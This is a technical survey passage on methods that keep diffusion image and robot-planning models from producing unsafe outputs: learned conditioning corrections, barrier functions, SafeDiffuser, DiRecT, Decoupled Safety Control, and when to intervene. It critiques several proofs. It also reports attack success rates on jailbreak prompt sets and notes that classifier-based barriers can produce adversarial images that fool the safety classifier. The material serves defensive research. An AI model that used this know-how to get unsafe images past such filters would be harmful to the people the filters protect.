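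Guo and colleagues train a second network for $\nabla h$. Over a short step of length $\Delta t$, the sample moves randomly by $\Delta x$, and $h$ changes by about $\nabla h\cdot\Delta x$. Multiply the change in $h$ by the change in $x$ and average over the random noise. Noise in different coordinates is uncorrelated, so the result is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta h\;\Delta x\big]}{g(t)^2\,\Delta t} \approx \nabla h(x,t).$$

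The second network learns to predict this quotient by minimizing an objective called the covariation loss. The sampler divides the second network's output by the first network's estimate of $h$.

Because the true $h$ is unknown, the calculation uses changes in the learned $h$. With infinitely small steps, the second network would reproduce the gradient of the first, including its ripples. With finite steps, the quotient is approximately that gradient averaged over the places where the next step could land. This averaging cancels out ripples much narrower than the step, but not broad errors in the learned $h$. Guo and colleagues say that the difference between the learned and true covariation is hard to bound, and they leave it as an unspecified term in their result.

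*Inference-Time Alignment for Diffusion Models via Variationally Stable Doob's Matching* (2026) adds a penalty on the gradient to the loss of the first regression. The paper proves that the resulting guidance converges to the true guidance and that the output distribution converges to the target. Jaiswal and Farooque point out that this guarantee requires every image to have a weight above some positive minimum. A hard safety constraint gives unsafe images a weight of zero, so the guarantee does not cover it.

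A developer could meet the requirement by giving unsafe images a weight of 0.01 instead of 0. For a prompt with 96.2% unsafe output, 20% of the target distribution would still be unsafe. A weight of 0.001 would reduce that share to 2.5%, but $h$ could be ten times smaller, which would make dividing by it less stable. Rejection sampling could then remove the remaining unsafe images, as with the soft target described earlier.

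### What the error bounds assume

The total variation bound of Guo and colleagues assumes that the error in $\nabla\log h$ is at most $\eta$ everywhere. Training only makes this error small on average along unguided runs, but Guo and colleagues conjecture that sufficiently flexible networks learn the gradient at every point.

If we accept a larger bound, it is enough to assume a mean squared error of $\eta^2$ along unguided runs, which is a weaker assumption. At any noise level, the exactly conditioned process visits a state at most $1/P(\text{safe})$ times as often as the unguided one, so the mean squared error along conditioned runs is at most $\eta^2/P(\text{safe})$. The proof then holds with $\eta/\sqrt{P(\text{safe})}$ in place of $\eta$. The factor $1/\sqrt{P(\text{safe})}$ is about 5 when 3.8% of the output is safe and 1.05 when 90% is.

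Guo and colleagues also bound the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far one would have to move samples from one distribution to turn it into the other. For two distributions it is the root mean squared distance between paired samples, under the best possible pairing. The result has the form

$$W_2 \le e^{-\Lambda T}\,W_2^{\text{start}} + C\,(\varepsilon + \eta + \gamma).$$

Here $T$ is the length of the diffusion process, $W_2^{\text{start}}$ is the error in the starting distribution, $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the score, and $\gamma$ measures how differently small disturbances grow under the model's process and the true one. The rate $\Lambda$ is positive under the paper's assumptions, so the effect of the starting error gradually shrinks as the process runs.

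Those assumptions exclude realistic image distributions. The density of noisy images must be strongly log-concave at every noise level, so it must have a single peak and fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian. Photographs form many separate clusters, and even the two-outcome example has two peaks at low noise. The safe probability $h$ must also be strongly log-concave.

According to Guo and colleagues, the Wasserstein bound, unlike the total variation bound, does not scale with $1/P(\text{safe})$. That factor does not appear in the formula, but the bound still depends on how rare safe outputs are, through the constant $C$. They assume that the average of $h^{-3/2}$ over conditioned runs is at most $K$, and in their proof $C$ grows with $\sqrt{K}$. By Jensen's inequality, this average is at least $P(\text{safe})^{-3/2}$. For a prompt with 3.8% safe output, $\sqrt{K}$ is at least 12. This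 dependence is milder than in the total variation bound, where the corresponding factor is 39.

### Tests of the two losses

The first tests used Gaussians, for which the exact score and answer are known. In one dimension, Guo and colleagues conditioned a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 4 on values above 3, which have a total probability of 16%. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the samples and the target was 0.069 with the martingale loss alone and 0.044 when they added the covariation loss. Both fits are fairly close, but the reported p-values are below $10^{-49}$, so sampling noise cannot explain the remaining differences. In two dimensions, with both coordinates required to exceed 1, the Wasserstein-2 distance fell from 0.345 to 0.077.

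A test on share prices was more demanding. The model generated 64 days of returns for four US stocks, and the condition required Tesla's cumulative log return over the last ten days to be below $-5\%$. Among the model's own runs that met the condition, one outcome, the mean five-day return of a portfolio with equal amounts of each stock, was $-2.21\%$.

| Guidance weight | Martingale loss | With covariation loss |
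|---|---|---|
| 1 | $-0.01\%$ | $-0.36\%$ |
| 2 | $-0.40\%$ | $-1.13\%$ |
| 5 | $-1.34\%$ | $-3.41\%$ |

An exact correction would reproduce $-2.21\%$ at a weight of 1. Both learned corrections were much too weak, though the covariation loss helped. Guo and colleagues chose weights of 5 and 2 for the two methods. On later market data, the 5% and 10% quantiles of the generated returns were within one percentage point of the real ones, but the mean loss of the equal-weight portfolio was still only about half the real loss.

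The learned guidance did not guarantee that samples fell within the target set either. In a test with exponentially distributed values that had to exceed 1, about 9% of the samples fell below 1. Guo and colleagues regard this soft constraint as useful for simulating a hospital under stress, because it keeps some variety. In a safety filter, the same failure rate would make roughly one image in eleven unsafe.

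### Combining separately learned constraints

A service may want to exclude nudity, gore and copies of private photographs, and it is convenient to train one network for each. Let $A$ and $B$ be the events that the finished image passes two checks. The probability that it passes both is

$$\Pr(A \text{ and } B \mid x_t) = \Pr(A \mid x_t)\,\Pr(B \mid A,\, x_t).$$

The sum of the two corrections, $\nabla\log h_A + \nabla\log h_B$, uses $\Pr(B \mid x_t)$ for the last factor. Jaiswal and Farooque show that the sum is exact if the results of the two checks are independent given $x_t$ at every noise level. Since $x_t$ is almost pure noise at the start of sampling, this practically requires the results to be independent across the model's whole output.

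Safety categories often overlap, which makes the sum too strong. If two networks detect exactly the same thing, adding their corrections is the same as using one with a weight of 2. The sum is too weak when two checks rarely pass together, because each correction may pull the sample towards images that fail the other check.

In practice, adding corrections has worked better than the theory guarantees, at least as measured by the share of images that meet the constraints. For handwritten digits that had to be both even and greater than 5, the share rose from 16.1% to 67.3%. Jaiswal and Farooque also combined two conflicting constraints on CIFAR-10, many red pixels and low colour saturation. Only 1.28% of the training images meet both, whereas 6.69% would if the constraints were independent. Guidance with a weight of 10 increased the joint success rate from 0.5% to 83.4%. It is much harder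 to tell whether the generated images occur in the right proportions, because only 140 test images meet both constraints and FID is unreliable with so few.

A joint network avoids the independence assumption. The developer labels each training image 1 only if it passes every check, and the same regression estimates the probability of passing them all. The developer must train a new network whenever the list of checks changes, but training the one for Stable Diffusion took about five minutes once the images had labels.

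## Barrier functions and other control methods

Learned corrections are meant to produce the right distribution but let some unsafe samples through. Control engineers usually prioritize preventing every unsafe outcome, even if this changes how the system would otherwise behave. For example, a robot arm must stay clear of a wall on every run. Their standard tool for this is the barrier function, which several groups have applied to diffusion sampling.

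A barrier function $b(x)$ is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For a car that must stay two metres behind another, $b$ could be the gap minus two metres. The controller accepts any action for which

$$\frac{db}{dt} \ge -k\,b(x),$$

with a positive constant $k$. Far from the edge, $b$ may fall quickly. At the edge the right-hand side is zero, so $b$ cannot fall and the system cannot leave. If a planned action breaks the rule, the controller substitutes the closest action that satisfies it. For a system that moves in steps, the rule becomes

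$$b(x_{\text{next}}) \ge (1-\kappa)\,b(x), \qquad 0 < \kappa \le 1,$$

so a value of $b$ that starts non-negative stays non-negative.

The argument holds only if the starting point is safe, but a diffusion sampler starts from noise, which almost never satisfies a constraint on finished images. When $b$ is negative, the rule only requires the violation to shrink by a fraction $\kappa$ at each step. With $\kappa = 0.1$, half a percent of the original violation can remain after 50 steps. With $\kappa = 1$, the first step must move the sample into the safe set. The sample must then satisfy a constraint meant for clean images at a step where the network was trained on noisy ones.

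### A safe set that tightens during sampling

Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti avoid this problem by relaxing the constraint at first. Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, replace $b$ with

$$\tilde b(x,t) = b(x) + r(t).$$

The allowance $r(t)$ starts at least as large as the violation of the initial noise and shrinks to zero by the end of sampling. The samples with $\tilde b \ge 0$ form a tube that contains the starting noise at $t=1$ and coincides with the safe set at $t=0$. Each step then works as follows:

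1. Draw the random noise for this step and compute where the ordinary sampler would land.
2. Check whether $\tilde b$ there is at least $(1-\kappa)$ times its current value.
3. If it is, accept the step. Otherwise, add the smallest correction that makes the condition true.

Suppose a sample is a single number, and "safe" means $x \ge 0$, so $b(x) = x$. A run starts at $-1$ and has four steps, with lower limits of $-0.75$, $-0.5$, $-0.25$ and $0$. With $\kappa = 1$, the sample only has to stay above the current limit. One possible run is:

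| Step | Ordinary sampler would land at | Lower limit | Correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $-0.90$ | $-0.75$ | 0.15 | $-0.75$ |
| 2 | $-0.40$ | $-0.50$ | 0 | $-0.40$ |
| 3 | $-0.35$ | $-0.25$ | 0.10 | $-0.25$ |
| 4 | $-0.30$ | $0$ | 0.30 | $0$ |

The guarantee of Gadginmath and colleagues follows by induction. The initial noise lies in the tube, and if one sample lies in the tube, the condition puts the next one there too. At the last step the tube is the safe set, so the final sample is safe. The proof holds for every sequence of random noise and for a safe set of any shape, and it does not require an accurate network.

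However, the algorithm enforces a simpler condition than the theorem assumes. Finding the smallest correction for a curved barrier is difficult, so the algorithm replaces $\tilde b$ with a linear approximation around the current sample. The correction then points along $\nabla b$, and its length is the shortfall divided by $\lVert\nabla b\rVert$. The approximation is exact in the scalar example. For a curved barrier with random noise, the error in one step is proportional to the step length. Halving the step length halves the error per step but doubles the number of steps, so the total error does not necessarily become small. Gadginmath and colleagues give no bound on the total error. A developer can still compute $b$ for the finished sample and discard the sample if $b$ is negative.

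### Why the controller must see the noise

Suppose the controller in the example had to choose its correction before the program drew the noise, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2. To stay above $-0.75$, it could aim for $-0.35$, two standard deviations higher. The sample would still fall below the limit 2.3% of the time. A larger push would make this rarer, but no finite push could rule it out, because Gaussian noise is unbounded. A drone's controller has this problem with gusts of wind, but a sampling program generates its own noise, so it can draw the noise first and then correct the result.

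The difference caused an error in the control literature. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020) included a theorem that a controller using only the current state keeps the system safe with probability one if the expected rate of change of $b$ is always at least $-b$. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) showed that both the theorem and its proof are wrong. A simple counterexample is $dx = -x\,dt + dW$ with $b(x) = x$. The drift satisfies the condition with equality, but the noise does not weaken near zero, and the process is certain to cross zero eventually.

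So and colleagues also proved that another kind of barrier, which becomes infinite at the edge of the safe set, does keep the system safe with probability one. Its controls may have to be infinitely strong, as *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) also notes. Similarly, the exact correction $\nabla\log h$ depends only on the current sample and grows without limit for samples that are still unsafe just before the end. This guarantees a safe final sample in continuous time, but a controller that depends only on the state loses the guarantee when the number of steps is finite.

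### Membership without the right distribution

The run in the table ended at exactly 0. If the model's outputs have a continuous density, that value has probability zero under both the model and $p_{\text{safe}}$. In the earlier example with only two possible images, $+1$ and $-1$, 0 is a grey pixel that the model would never produce.

A one-step example shows the size of the distortion. Suppose negative outputs are unsafe and the ordinary sampler's last step would give a standard Gaussian. Exact conditioning keeps the positive half and doubles its density, which gives a mean of 0.80. The barrier method moves every negative output to 0, so half of its outputs are exactly 0 and the mean is 0.40. All of its outputs are safe, but the total variation distance between their distribution and $p_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.5.

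In *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control*, Zhang, Papachristodoulou and colleagues (2025) show a similar effect in two dimensions. They sampled from a Gaussian with a forbidden disc and moved the sample to the nearest permitted point whenever a step entered the disc. The sampling paths concentrated mostly on the disc's edge. Two other methods, which applied gradually adjusted penalties, spread the paths more widely.

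Gadginmath and colleagues state a theorem that is supposed to limit the distortion. According to this theorem, the KL divergence of the guided outputs from the unguided ones is at most

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \frac{\lVert u_k\rVert^2}{g(t_k)^2}\,\Delta t\right],$$

where $u_k\,\Delta t$ is the correction at step $k$. In the one-step example this bound is 0.25 nats. The true divergence is infinite, because the guided sampler gives positive probability to a single point that has zero probability under the ordinary one.

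The proof of the distortion bound treats the corrected step as a Gaussian with a shifted mean. This is valid when the controller chooses the correction before seeing the noise, as in the least-effort account of exact conditioning. If the correction depends on the noise, the controller can guarantee membership, but the corrected step is no longer Gaussian, so the bound is invalid.

The barrier can also change runs that would have ended safely. The experiments by Gadginmath and colleagues use a rate equivalent to $\kappa = 0.0025$ with 200 steps, so $\tilde b$ can lose at most 39% of its value over a run. In the scalar case, a run whose starting noise is $x = 2$ must therefore end above 1.2, whereas exact conditioning would also allow it to end at 0.5, which is equally safe.

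### Tests with a fixed image patch

The main image test did not involve harmful content. Gadginmath and colleagues used a model that generates bedrooms at 256 by 256 pixels, and required a patch of 50 by 70 pixels to match a given picture of a window. Each pixel in the patch had its own barrier,

$$b_p(x) = 0.005 - v_p\,\lVert x_p - x_p^*\rVert^2,$$

where $x_p^*$ is the required colour and the weight $v_p$ falls from 1 to 0 near the patch's border so that the window blends into the room. All the generated images met the constraint. With 200 steps, the model placed a plausible bedroom around the window. With 50 steps, the window was still correct, but the room looked worse.

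To measure side effects, they covered the patch and compared 500 guided images with 500 unguided ones for each of four ways of shrinking the allowance $r(t)$. They used the Vendi score, FID and the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which is similar to FID but lacks its small-sample bias.

| Measure, outside the patch | Unguided | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| Vendi score | 7.35 | 6.62 to 6.66 |
| FID from the unguided images | – | 47.09 to 47.22 |
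| KID from the unguided images | – | 0.0101 to 0.0104 |

FID and KID have no "before" value here, since both measure the distance between the guided and unguided images. The FID of 47 is hard to interpret because two sets of 500 unguided images would also have a nonzero FID, which the paper does not report. KID is more informative because its expected value would be zero if guidance changed nothing outside the patch, and the measured values are about five standard errors above zero.

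Exact conditioning on this window would also alter the rest of the room, since a window limits which rooms are plausible, so the change is not necessarily a fault. Gadginmath and colleagues attribute the 10% drop in diversity to the shared window. Testing this explanation would require samples from the model's own distribution of bedrooms with that window, which rejection sampling would almost never produce.

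The perfect success rate also does not directly test the theorem. The allowance started 0.01 above the initial violation, so at the stated rate the theorem's condition requires a final $b_p$ of at least 0.006. But the maximum of $b_p$, for a perfect match, is 0.005. The condition therefore cannot have held at every step, although the final images did meet the constraint. The linear approximation was also poor, with a largest single-step error between 5.8 and 22.7, depending on the schedule, compared with a tolerance of 0.005.

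The schedule $r(t) \propto t^3$, which produced the largest error, does 87.5% of its tightening in the first half of the run. Gadginmath and colleagues attribute the error to late tightening, but the exponential schedule they recommend for tightening early does slightly less of its tightening in that half (82%). None of the four schedules does most of its tightening in the second half.

In a second image test, the lower third of the picture had to be nearly black, though the requirement weakened towards the top of that region. A method that projects every noisy sample onto the constraint produced what looked like a strip of black tape. The barrier method produced dark furniture and met the constraint every time. This comparison relies on example images rather than a measurement of quality.

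A third test allowed either of two windows. The starting noise determined which one appeared, and both occurred across runs. Gadginmath and colleagues did not compare how often each occurred with the windows' relative probabilities under the unguided model, which exact conditioning would preserve.

The method worked less well on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the sampler works on latents and the barrier must be computed from the decoded image. A distinct region appeared in the right place, but it was blurred and had the wrong colours. Gadginmath and colleagues attribute this to the decoder not being invertible, but the guarantee does not require invertibility, because $b(D(z)) \ge 0$ already means that the decoded image $D(z)$ meets the constraint. More likely, the linear approximation fails when the barrier includes a deep network, or no latent decodes to the required patch within the tolerance.

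The barrier method's other tests came from physics and robotics. In one, a robot arm had to push a block to a target with smooth movements. The unguided planner broke the smoothness limit an average of 14 times per episode. With the barrier, the planner had no violations in 100 episodes, and its average task reward remained 0.92. Planning took 63 milliseconds instead of 47.

### When a classifier defines the safe set

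There is no pixel-level formula for nudity or gore, so a safety barrier would have to come from a learned classifier. If the classifier were NudeNet with a threshold of 0.6, $b(x)$ would be 0.6 minus the nude-class probability, and the theorem's guarantee would not cover nudity that NudeNet misses.

Gadginmath and colleagues tried barriers based on CLIP and on neural classifiers, and these failed several times. The classifiers sometimes gave unsafe samples a high safety score, which already satisfied the condition, so the method made no correction. The researchers warn that the formal guarantee can hold while the intended safety property fails.

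Making the smallest correction that satisfies a classifier-based barrier also risks producing an adversarial example, an image altered so that the classifier misclassifies it even though it looks no different to a person. A standard way to construct such examples is to search for the smallest change that reverses the classification, and the barrier performs a version of this search at every step. Corrected images also tend to end near the threshold, where the classifier is least certain.

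Exact conditioning on the same classifier would also pass on its mistakes, but only as often as they occur among the model's ordinary images. A barrier can steer samples towards those mistakes. Nobody has measured how often this happens, and Gadginmath and colleagues report no success rates for their classifier barriers.

### Robot planning with SafeDiffuser and DiRecT

*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a tightening safe set before the idea was applied to images. It applied barrier functions to diffusion models that plan robot movements, where each sample is a whole path and the constraint keeps every point on it away from obstacles. At each step, SafeDiffuser draws the ordinary next sample, including its noise, and then changes it as little as possible to satisfy the barrier condition.

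The basic version uses a fixed safe set. Points that start inside an obstacle move towards its edge, and points outside cannot enter it. Some points get stuck because they would have to cross the obstacle to reach a better path. A second version temporarily relaxes the condition. A third replaces $b(x) \ge 0$ with $b(x) \ge \gamma(t)$, where $\gamma$ starts at or below the barrier value of the initial noise and ends at 0. With $\gamma = -r$, this is the same tube as in the constricting-barrier method.

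Gadginmath and colleagues instead trace the tube to their own work on deterministic systems, *Constricting Tubes for Prescribed-Time Safe Control* (2026). That paper calculates the shortest time in which a machine of limited strength can reach safety by dividing the initial violation by the minimum rate at which the machine can reduce it. A sampler has no such limit because a program can add a correction of any size. Compared with SafeDiffuser, their main theoretical addition for sampling is a proof for discrete steps that treats the noise explicitly.

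Xiao and colleagues claim that the basic version reaches the safe set in finite time, but their proof only shows that the violation decays exponentially, so a small violation remains. In a test where a simulated walking robot had to avoid a roof, the barrier value for the more complex constraint was $-4.9$ without the method and $-0.00000007$ with it. The task score fell from 0.346 to 0.312.

Giaretta, Li and Azizan (2026), in *DiRecT*, argue that even a relaxed constraint on noisy samples restricts the sampler unnecessarily, because only the finished path has to be safe. They start from a control problem that minimises the expected effort, subject to the final sample lying in the safe set. Apart from the treatment of the starting noise, its solution is exact conditioning. Solving it is intractable, so DiRecT makes several approximations:

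1. It takes an ordinary denoising step and computes the predicted clean sample.
2. It finds the nearest point to this prediction in the safe set, or the best compromise if the task also has a cost, such as path length.
3. It shifts the noisy sample by $\alpha_t$ times the change in the prediction.
4. At the last step, it returns the safe point itself.

The output is guaranteed to be safe if the solver finds a safe point at the last step. As with Shielded Diffusion, the earlier steps make the result more natural but are not needed for the proof.

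DiRecT also constrains the average of the possible outcomes rather than the outcomes themselves. In the two-outcome example at $x = -1$ and $\bar\alpha = 0.5$, the predicted clean value is $-0.31$. If the safe set is $x \ge 0$, DiRecT moves the prediction to 0, while exact conditioning moves it to $+1$, the only safe value the model can produce. At $x = 0$ the prediction is already 0.80, so DiRecT does nothing, even though the outcome has a 10% chance of being unsafe.

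In practice, DiRecT was much safer than SafeDiffuser's basic version. The table gives the share of 100 runs in which the robot violated no safety constraint:

| Task | No safety method | SafeDiffuser | DiRecT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, easier obstacles | 0% | 4% | 97% |
| Maze, harder obstacles | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| Robot arm | 6% | 37% | 100% |

SafeDiffuser's guarantee covers the planned path, so these figures do not contradict it. Giaretta and colleagues measured the path the robot took, which can differ from the plan when the plan is physically unrealistic. They required all the constrained planners to respect an approximate model of the robot's movements, but SafeDiffuser's plans still failed in execution. DiRecT was also faster, taking 18 seconds per plan in the easier maze compared with SafeDiffuser's 149. Giaretta and colleagues did not include SafeDiffuser's version with a tightening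 limit in these comparisons or test DiRecT on images.

### Decoupled Safety Control

*Decoupled Safety Control* applies the language of control to harmful images. It adds to an existing safeguard, either SAFREE or Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD). The method describes each denoising step by a "control state" and chooses one of three actions: a full additional correction, a balanced correction that removes part of any conflict with the prompt, or no additional correction.

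To choose, it compares directions that the safeguard has already computed. A correction is admissible if it meets three conditions:

- Its score for preserving the harmless part of the prompt is at least 0.80.
- Its overlap with the direction to be preserved is at most 0.56.
- It affects at least 8% of the latent or prompt, where the safeguard provides such a map.

If both corrections qualify, the method uses the one that aligns better with the unsafe direction. If neither does, it applies only the safeguard. After 72% of the steps, it gradually weakens the added correction, by up to 85%. The thresholds come from a separate set of prompts and stay the same across all tests.

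None of this defines a safe set or keeps a sample inside one, and the paper claims no theorem. The method uses the estimated danger only to choose among the admissible corrections. A dangerous sample can therefore receive no addition because its unsafe and harmless features overlap too much, and a harmless sample can receive one. The method also becomes less strict towards the end of sampling, when a barrier would be strictest and exact conditioning can require its largest corrections.

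Even so, it achieves some of the lowest attack success rates for Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFREE | 0.278 | 0.353 | 0.601 |
| SAFREE + Decoupled Safety Control | 0.025 | 0.137 | 0.167 |
| SLD | 0.481 | 0.629 | 0.881 |
| SLD + Decoupled Safety Control | 0.089 | 0.060 | 0.169 |

On Ring-A-Bell's 79 prompts, the number of unsafe images with SAFREE falls from 22 to 2. The evidence is strongest for the 1,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts, where SAFREE with Decoupled Safety Control has a rate of unsafe images 25.6 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 22.4 to 28.8) than SAFREE with Safety-Guided Flow, the reference-image method described earlier.

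The improvement also appeared when people, rather than NudeNet, labelled the images. In the blind labelling described earlier, the students flagged 13.1% of the images from SAFREE with Decoupled Safety Control, compared with 47.9% for SAFREE with Safety-Guided Flow. With Stable Diffusion 3, the method also reduced SAFREE's rate on Ring-A-Bell from 0.278 to 0.038. It added about 0.16 seconds to the five seconds SAFREE takes per image.

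It is less clear why the method works. The researchers divided it into five parts and replaced one at a time with SAFREE's default behaviour. On MMA-Diffusion, the attack success rate rose from 0.167 to between 0.394 and 0.492, so replacing any one part lost more than half of the improvement. Replacing the part that sets the strength of the correction and weakens it late in sampling caused the largest loss. The paper was published without code, which makes these results harder to check.

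The gain was smaller for other kinds of harmful content. On the CoPro prompts, adding the method to SAFREE lowered the average Q16 score from 0.153 to 0.088. The share of images that human annotators judged harmful fell less, from 13.0% to 10.7%.

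## When in the sampling process to intervene

Many safety methods act during only part of a run. Safe Denoiser steers during the noisiest 22% of the process, *Decoupled Safety Control* weakens its correction after 72% of the steps, and one barrier method is strictest at the end. Experimental results on timing seem to conflict. In one set of tests, guidance prevented the most nudity when it acted at the very start, but in others, early guidance had little effect or produced the object it was supposed to remove.

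### The window tests of Safety-Guided Flow

The main evidence for intervening early comes from *Safety-Guided Flow*, the reference-image method. Combined with SAFREE, it reached attack success rates of 0.051 on Ring-A-Bell, 0.164 on UnlearnDiff and 0.423 on MMA-Diffusion, with its guidance applied from $t = 1.0$ to $t = 0.6$.

Kim, Kim and Park then varied the window in three ways:

| Test | Windows | Strength of the push |
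|---|---|---|
| Equal strength | From 1.0 to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 or 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Equal total | The same | Strength times window length fixed at 0.006 |
| Moving window | 1.0–0.8, 0.8–0.6, and so on down to 0.2–0.05 | 0.03 |

The earliest windows gave the lowest attack success rates in all three tests and on all three prompt sets. The rate rose as the window became longer or moved later. Safe Denoiser showed the same pattern, except for the longest equal-strength window on Ring-A-Bell.

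The moving-window test shows that late guidance alone achieves less. The equal-total test is harder to interpret because a longer window also weakens the early guidance. For the longest window, the strength falls from 0.03 to about 0.006, and that may be the only reason for the higher rate.

The most surprising result was that, in the equal-strength test, runs that received more guidance after the first fifth of the process produced more nudity, even though all runs had received the same guidance until then. Kim, Kim and Park show examples in which nudity reappears as the window grows, and they attribute this to instability caused by prolonged guidance. The guidance may also have been too strong. Its strength was 0.03, which is 20 times the 0.0015 listed for the main results. The 0.0015 could be a misprint for 0.015, which the equal-total test uses for the same window, but even then the guidance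 was twice as strong.

In a two-dimensional test, the data formed a ring of eight clusters, one of them forbidden, and the correct output would match the other seven. The squared Wasserstein distance from the output to those seven clusters was 1.009 when the push acted throughout sampling and 0.937 when it stopped halfway, an improvement of only 7%.

Longer guidance did help against copying. Kim, Kim and Park trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 until it reproduced its training images, then used those images as references. The 95th percentile of similarity between generated and training images was 0.437 without guidance, 0.338 with the window 1.0–0.8 and 0.317 with the window 1.0–0.05. Guidance during the first fifth of the process thus achieved about 83% of the reduction. Continuing it to 0.05 achieved the rest but somewhat reduced image quality.

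*Decoupled Safety Control* is further evidence that late guidance need not be harmful. It applies full-strength correction for much longer than *Safety-Guided Flow*, yet resulted in far fewer unsafe images on MMA-Diffusion when each method was added to SAFREE. The two methods differ in much more than timing, so this comparison does not show which window is best.

### What the barrier theorem assumes

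Kim, Kim and Park also support early guidance with a theorem about barrier functions. Let $s$ run from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished image), and let $b(x)$ be non-negative for safe samples and negative for unsafe ones. The guided sampler follows

$$\frac{dx}{ds} = f(s,x) + \beta(s)\,\nabla E(x),$$

where $f$ is the unguided velocity, $\nabla E$ points away from the references and $\beta$ is the strength of the push. The theorem makes two assumptions about samples near the border of the safe set, where $|b(x)| \le \delta$:

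- The push points into the safe set: $\nabla b\cdot\nabla E \ge \mu > 0$.
- The unguided velocity has little effect on $b$: $|\nabla b\cdot f| \le L(s)\,|b|$.

According to the theorem, the sample reaches $b \ge \delta$ by time $s_c$ if

$$e^{\Lambda(0)}\,b(x_0) + \mu\int_0^{s_c} e^{\Lambda(u)}\,\beta(u)\,du \;\ge\; \delta, \qquad \Lambda(u) = \int_u^{s_c} L(\tau)\,d\tau .$$

The factor $e^{\Lambda(u)}$ is largest at the start, so early guidance has more effect. With $L = 2$ and $s_c = 1$, a unit of guidance at the start has 7.4 times the effect of one at the end.

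The second assumption largely presupposes that stopping early is safe. Under it, the unguided velocity cannot carry a sample across the border, where $b$ is zero. Near the border, $|b|$ can shrink at most exponentially, so it never reaches zero in finite time without guidance. Once guidance has moved a sample into the safe set, the assumption therefore keeps it there. Kim, Kim and Park add a separate assumption that samples stay safe after $s_c$, but near the border this already follows from the second assumption.

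The two-outcome example, in which the finished image is $+1$ (safe) or $-1$ (unsafe), violates the second assumption. Suppose $b(x) = x$ and 96.2% of outputs are unsafe. The deterministic sampler then takes every starting value below about 1.77 to $-1$. An unguided run that starts at $+1$, on the safe side, still crosses the border and ends at $-1$, so an early push that moved a sample to $+1$ and then stopped would not make it safe.

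Kim, Kim and Park defend the assumption by arguing that a sample near the unsafe region is probably almost finished, when denoising steps are small. This is plausible late in sampling, but the theorem requires the assumption to hold from $s = 0$, when the recommended guidance acts. They also note that the argument fails for some masked diffusion language models, which make larger changes towards the end.

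The proof also has a gap. It uses the inequality $\nabla b\cdot f \ge L\,b$, which follows from the second assumption only where $b \le 0$. Where $b > 0$, and the sample is safe, the assumption gives only $\nabla b\cdot f \ge -L\,b$. Using this inequality in the calculation replaces $e^{\Lambda(u)}$ with $e^{-\Lambda(u)}$, so later guidance has more weight. The conclusion that earlier guidance is better therefore holds only while the sample is unsafe.

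Even where the proof is valid, the condition is only sufficient. A schedule that fails it may still produce safe images, and increasing the left-hand side doesn't necessarily make a schedule work better. For a given deadline, extra guidance can only increase the left-hand side, so the theorem cannot explain why longer windows at equal strength led to more nudity.

The first assumption is also hard to satisfy, and Kim, Kim and Park acknowledge this by listing the alignment between the push and the border as a limitation. Because the push fades with distance from the references, no useful $\mu$ exists for unsafe images that are unlike any of the references.

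### Negative prompts that come too early

The main evidence against intervening very early comes from a study of ordinary objects. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (Ban, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined cross-attention maps in Stable Diffusion 2, using 30 sampling steps. These maps show how strongly the network links each word to each part of the picture. When the user asked for a woman with glasses, the map for "glasses" settled on her head within the first four steps. When "glasses" was in the negative prompt instead, the map took until the eighth step to settle there.

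Ban and colleagues attribute the delay to the way the two prompts interact. The network processes each prompt separately and combines only the resulting noise predictions. It can therefore match the negative prompt to the woman's face only after the user's prompt has started to form it. Across ten pairs of prompts, the relative attention to nouns in the negative prompt peaked at about step 5. For adjectives such as "ugly", it levelled off at about step 10.

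If the negative prompt acts even earlier, it can produce the object. In one example, the model drew no glasses without a negative prompt, but drew them when "glasses" was the negative prompt for only the first three steps. Ban and colleagues call this reverse activation. Subtracting the pattern of an object from a plain background leaves an imprint of the same shape, which the model then starts to develop into the object. The object can emerge unless the negative prompt stays on and suppresses it.

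They tested the first part of this explanation on five pairs of prompts, with ten starting noises for each pair. The negative prompt did increase the component of the ordinary prediction that pointed towards the unwanted object. Their evidence that the model then continues in that direction is weaker. They found that successive noise predictions were up to 99.5% similar, but successive noisy images contain nearly the same noise, so the predictions would be similar even if the model had no such tendency.

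Ban and colleagues also measured how many consecutive steps of negative prompting it took to remove an object. In one case, removal took about 10 steps when prompting began at the first step and about 4 when it began at the sixth. Both periods ended at about the same point, so the first five steps contributed little. Prompting that began after step 11 did not remove the object.

A larger test used 1,000 prompts from each of six datasets and compared negative prompting at every step with prompting only from step 5 to step 15:

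| Judge | Removed, all steps | Removed, steps 5–15 | Shorter window closer to the original image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 63.5% | 54.2% | 82.8% |
| People | 80.4% | 65.1% | 88.5% |

The published table's caption reverses the two removal columns, but its success ratios fit only the order used here. Prompting at every step removed more objects, while prompting only in the shorter window changed the rest of the picture less. Reverse activation therefore does not mean that a safety method should skip the first steps, especially if it continues to act afterwards.

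*Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* also starts with weak guidance, but for a different reason. At high noise, the estimated odds that set the guidance weight are close to their overall average, which, according to the paper, should be low. In its Stable Diffusion examples, the weight peaked at different times for different prompts and runs, and guidance that became active earlier changed the image more.

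### Brief windows in which content is decided

A common explanation for such results is that a diffusion model determines each feature of an image during a short part of sampling. *Critical windows* (2024) studies these intervals mathematically. The noisy sample contains almost no information about a feature before its interval begins, and the feature is practically fixed once the interval ends.

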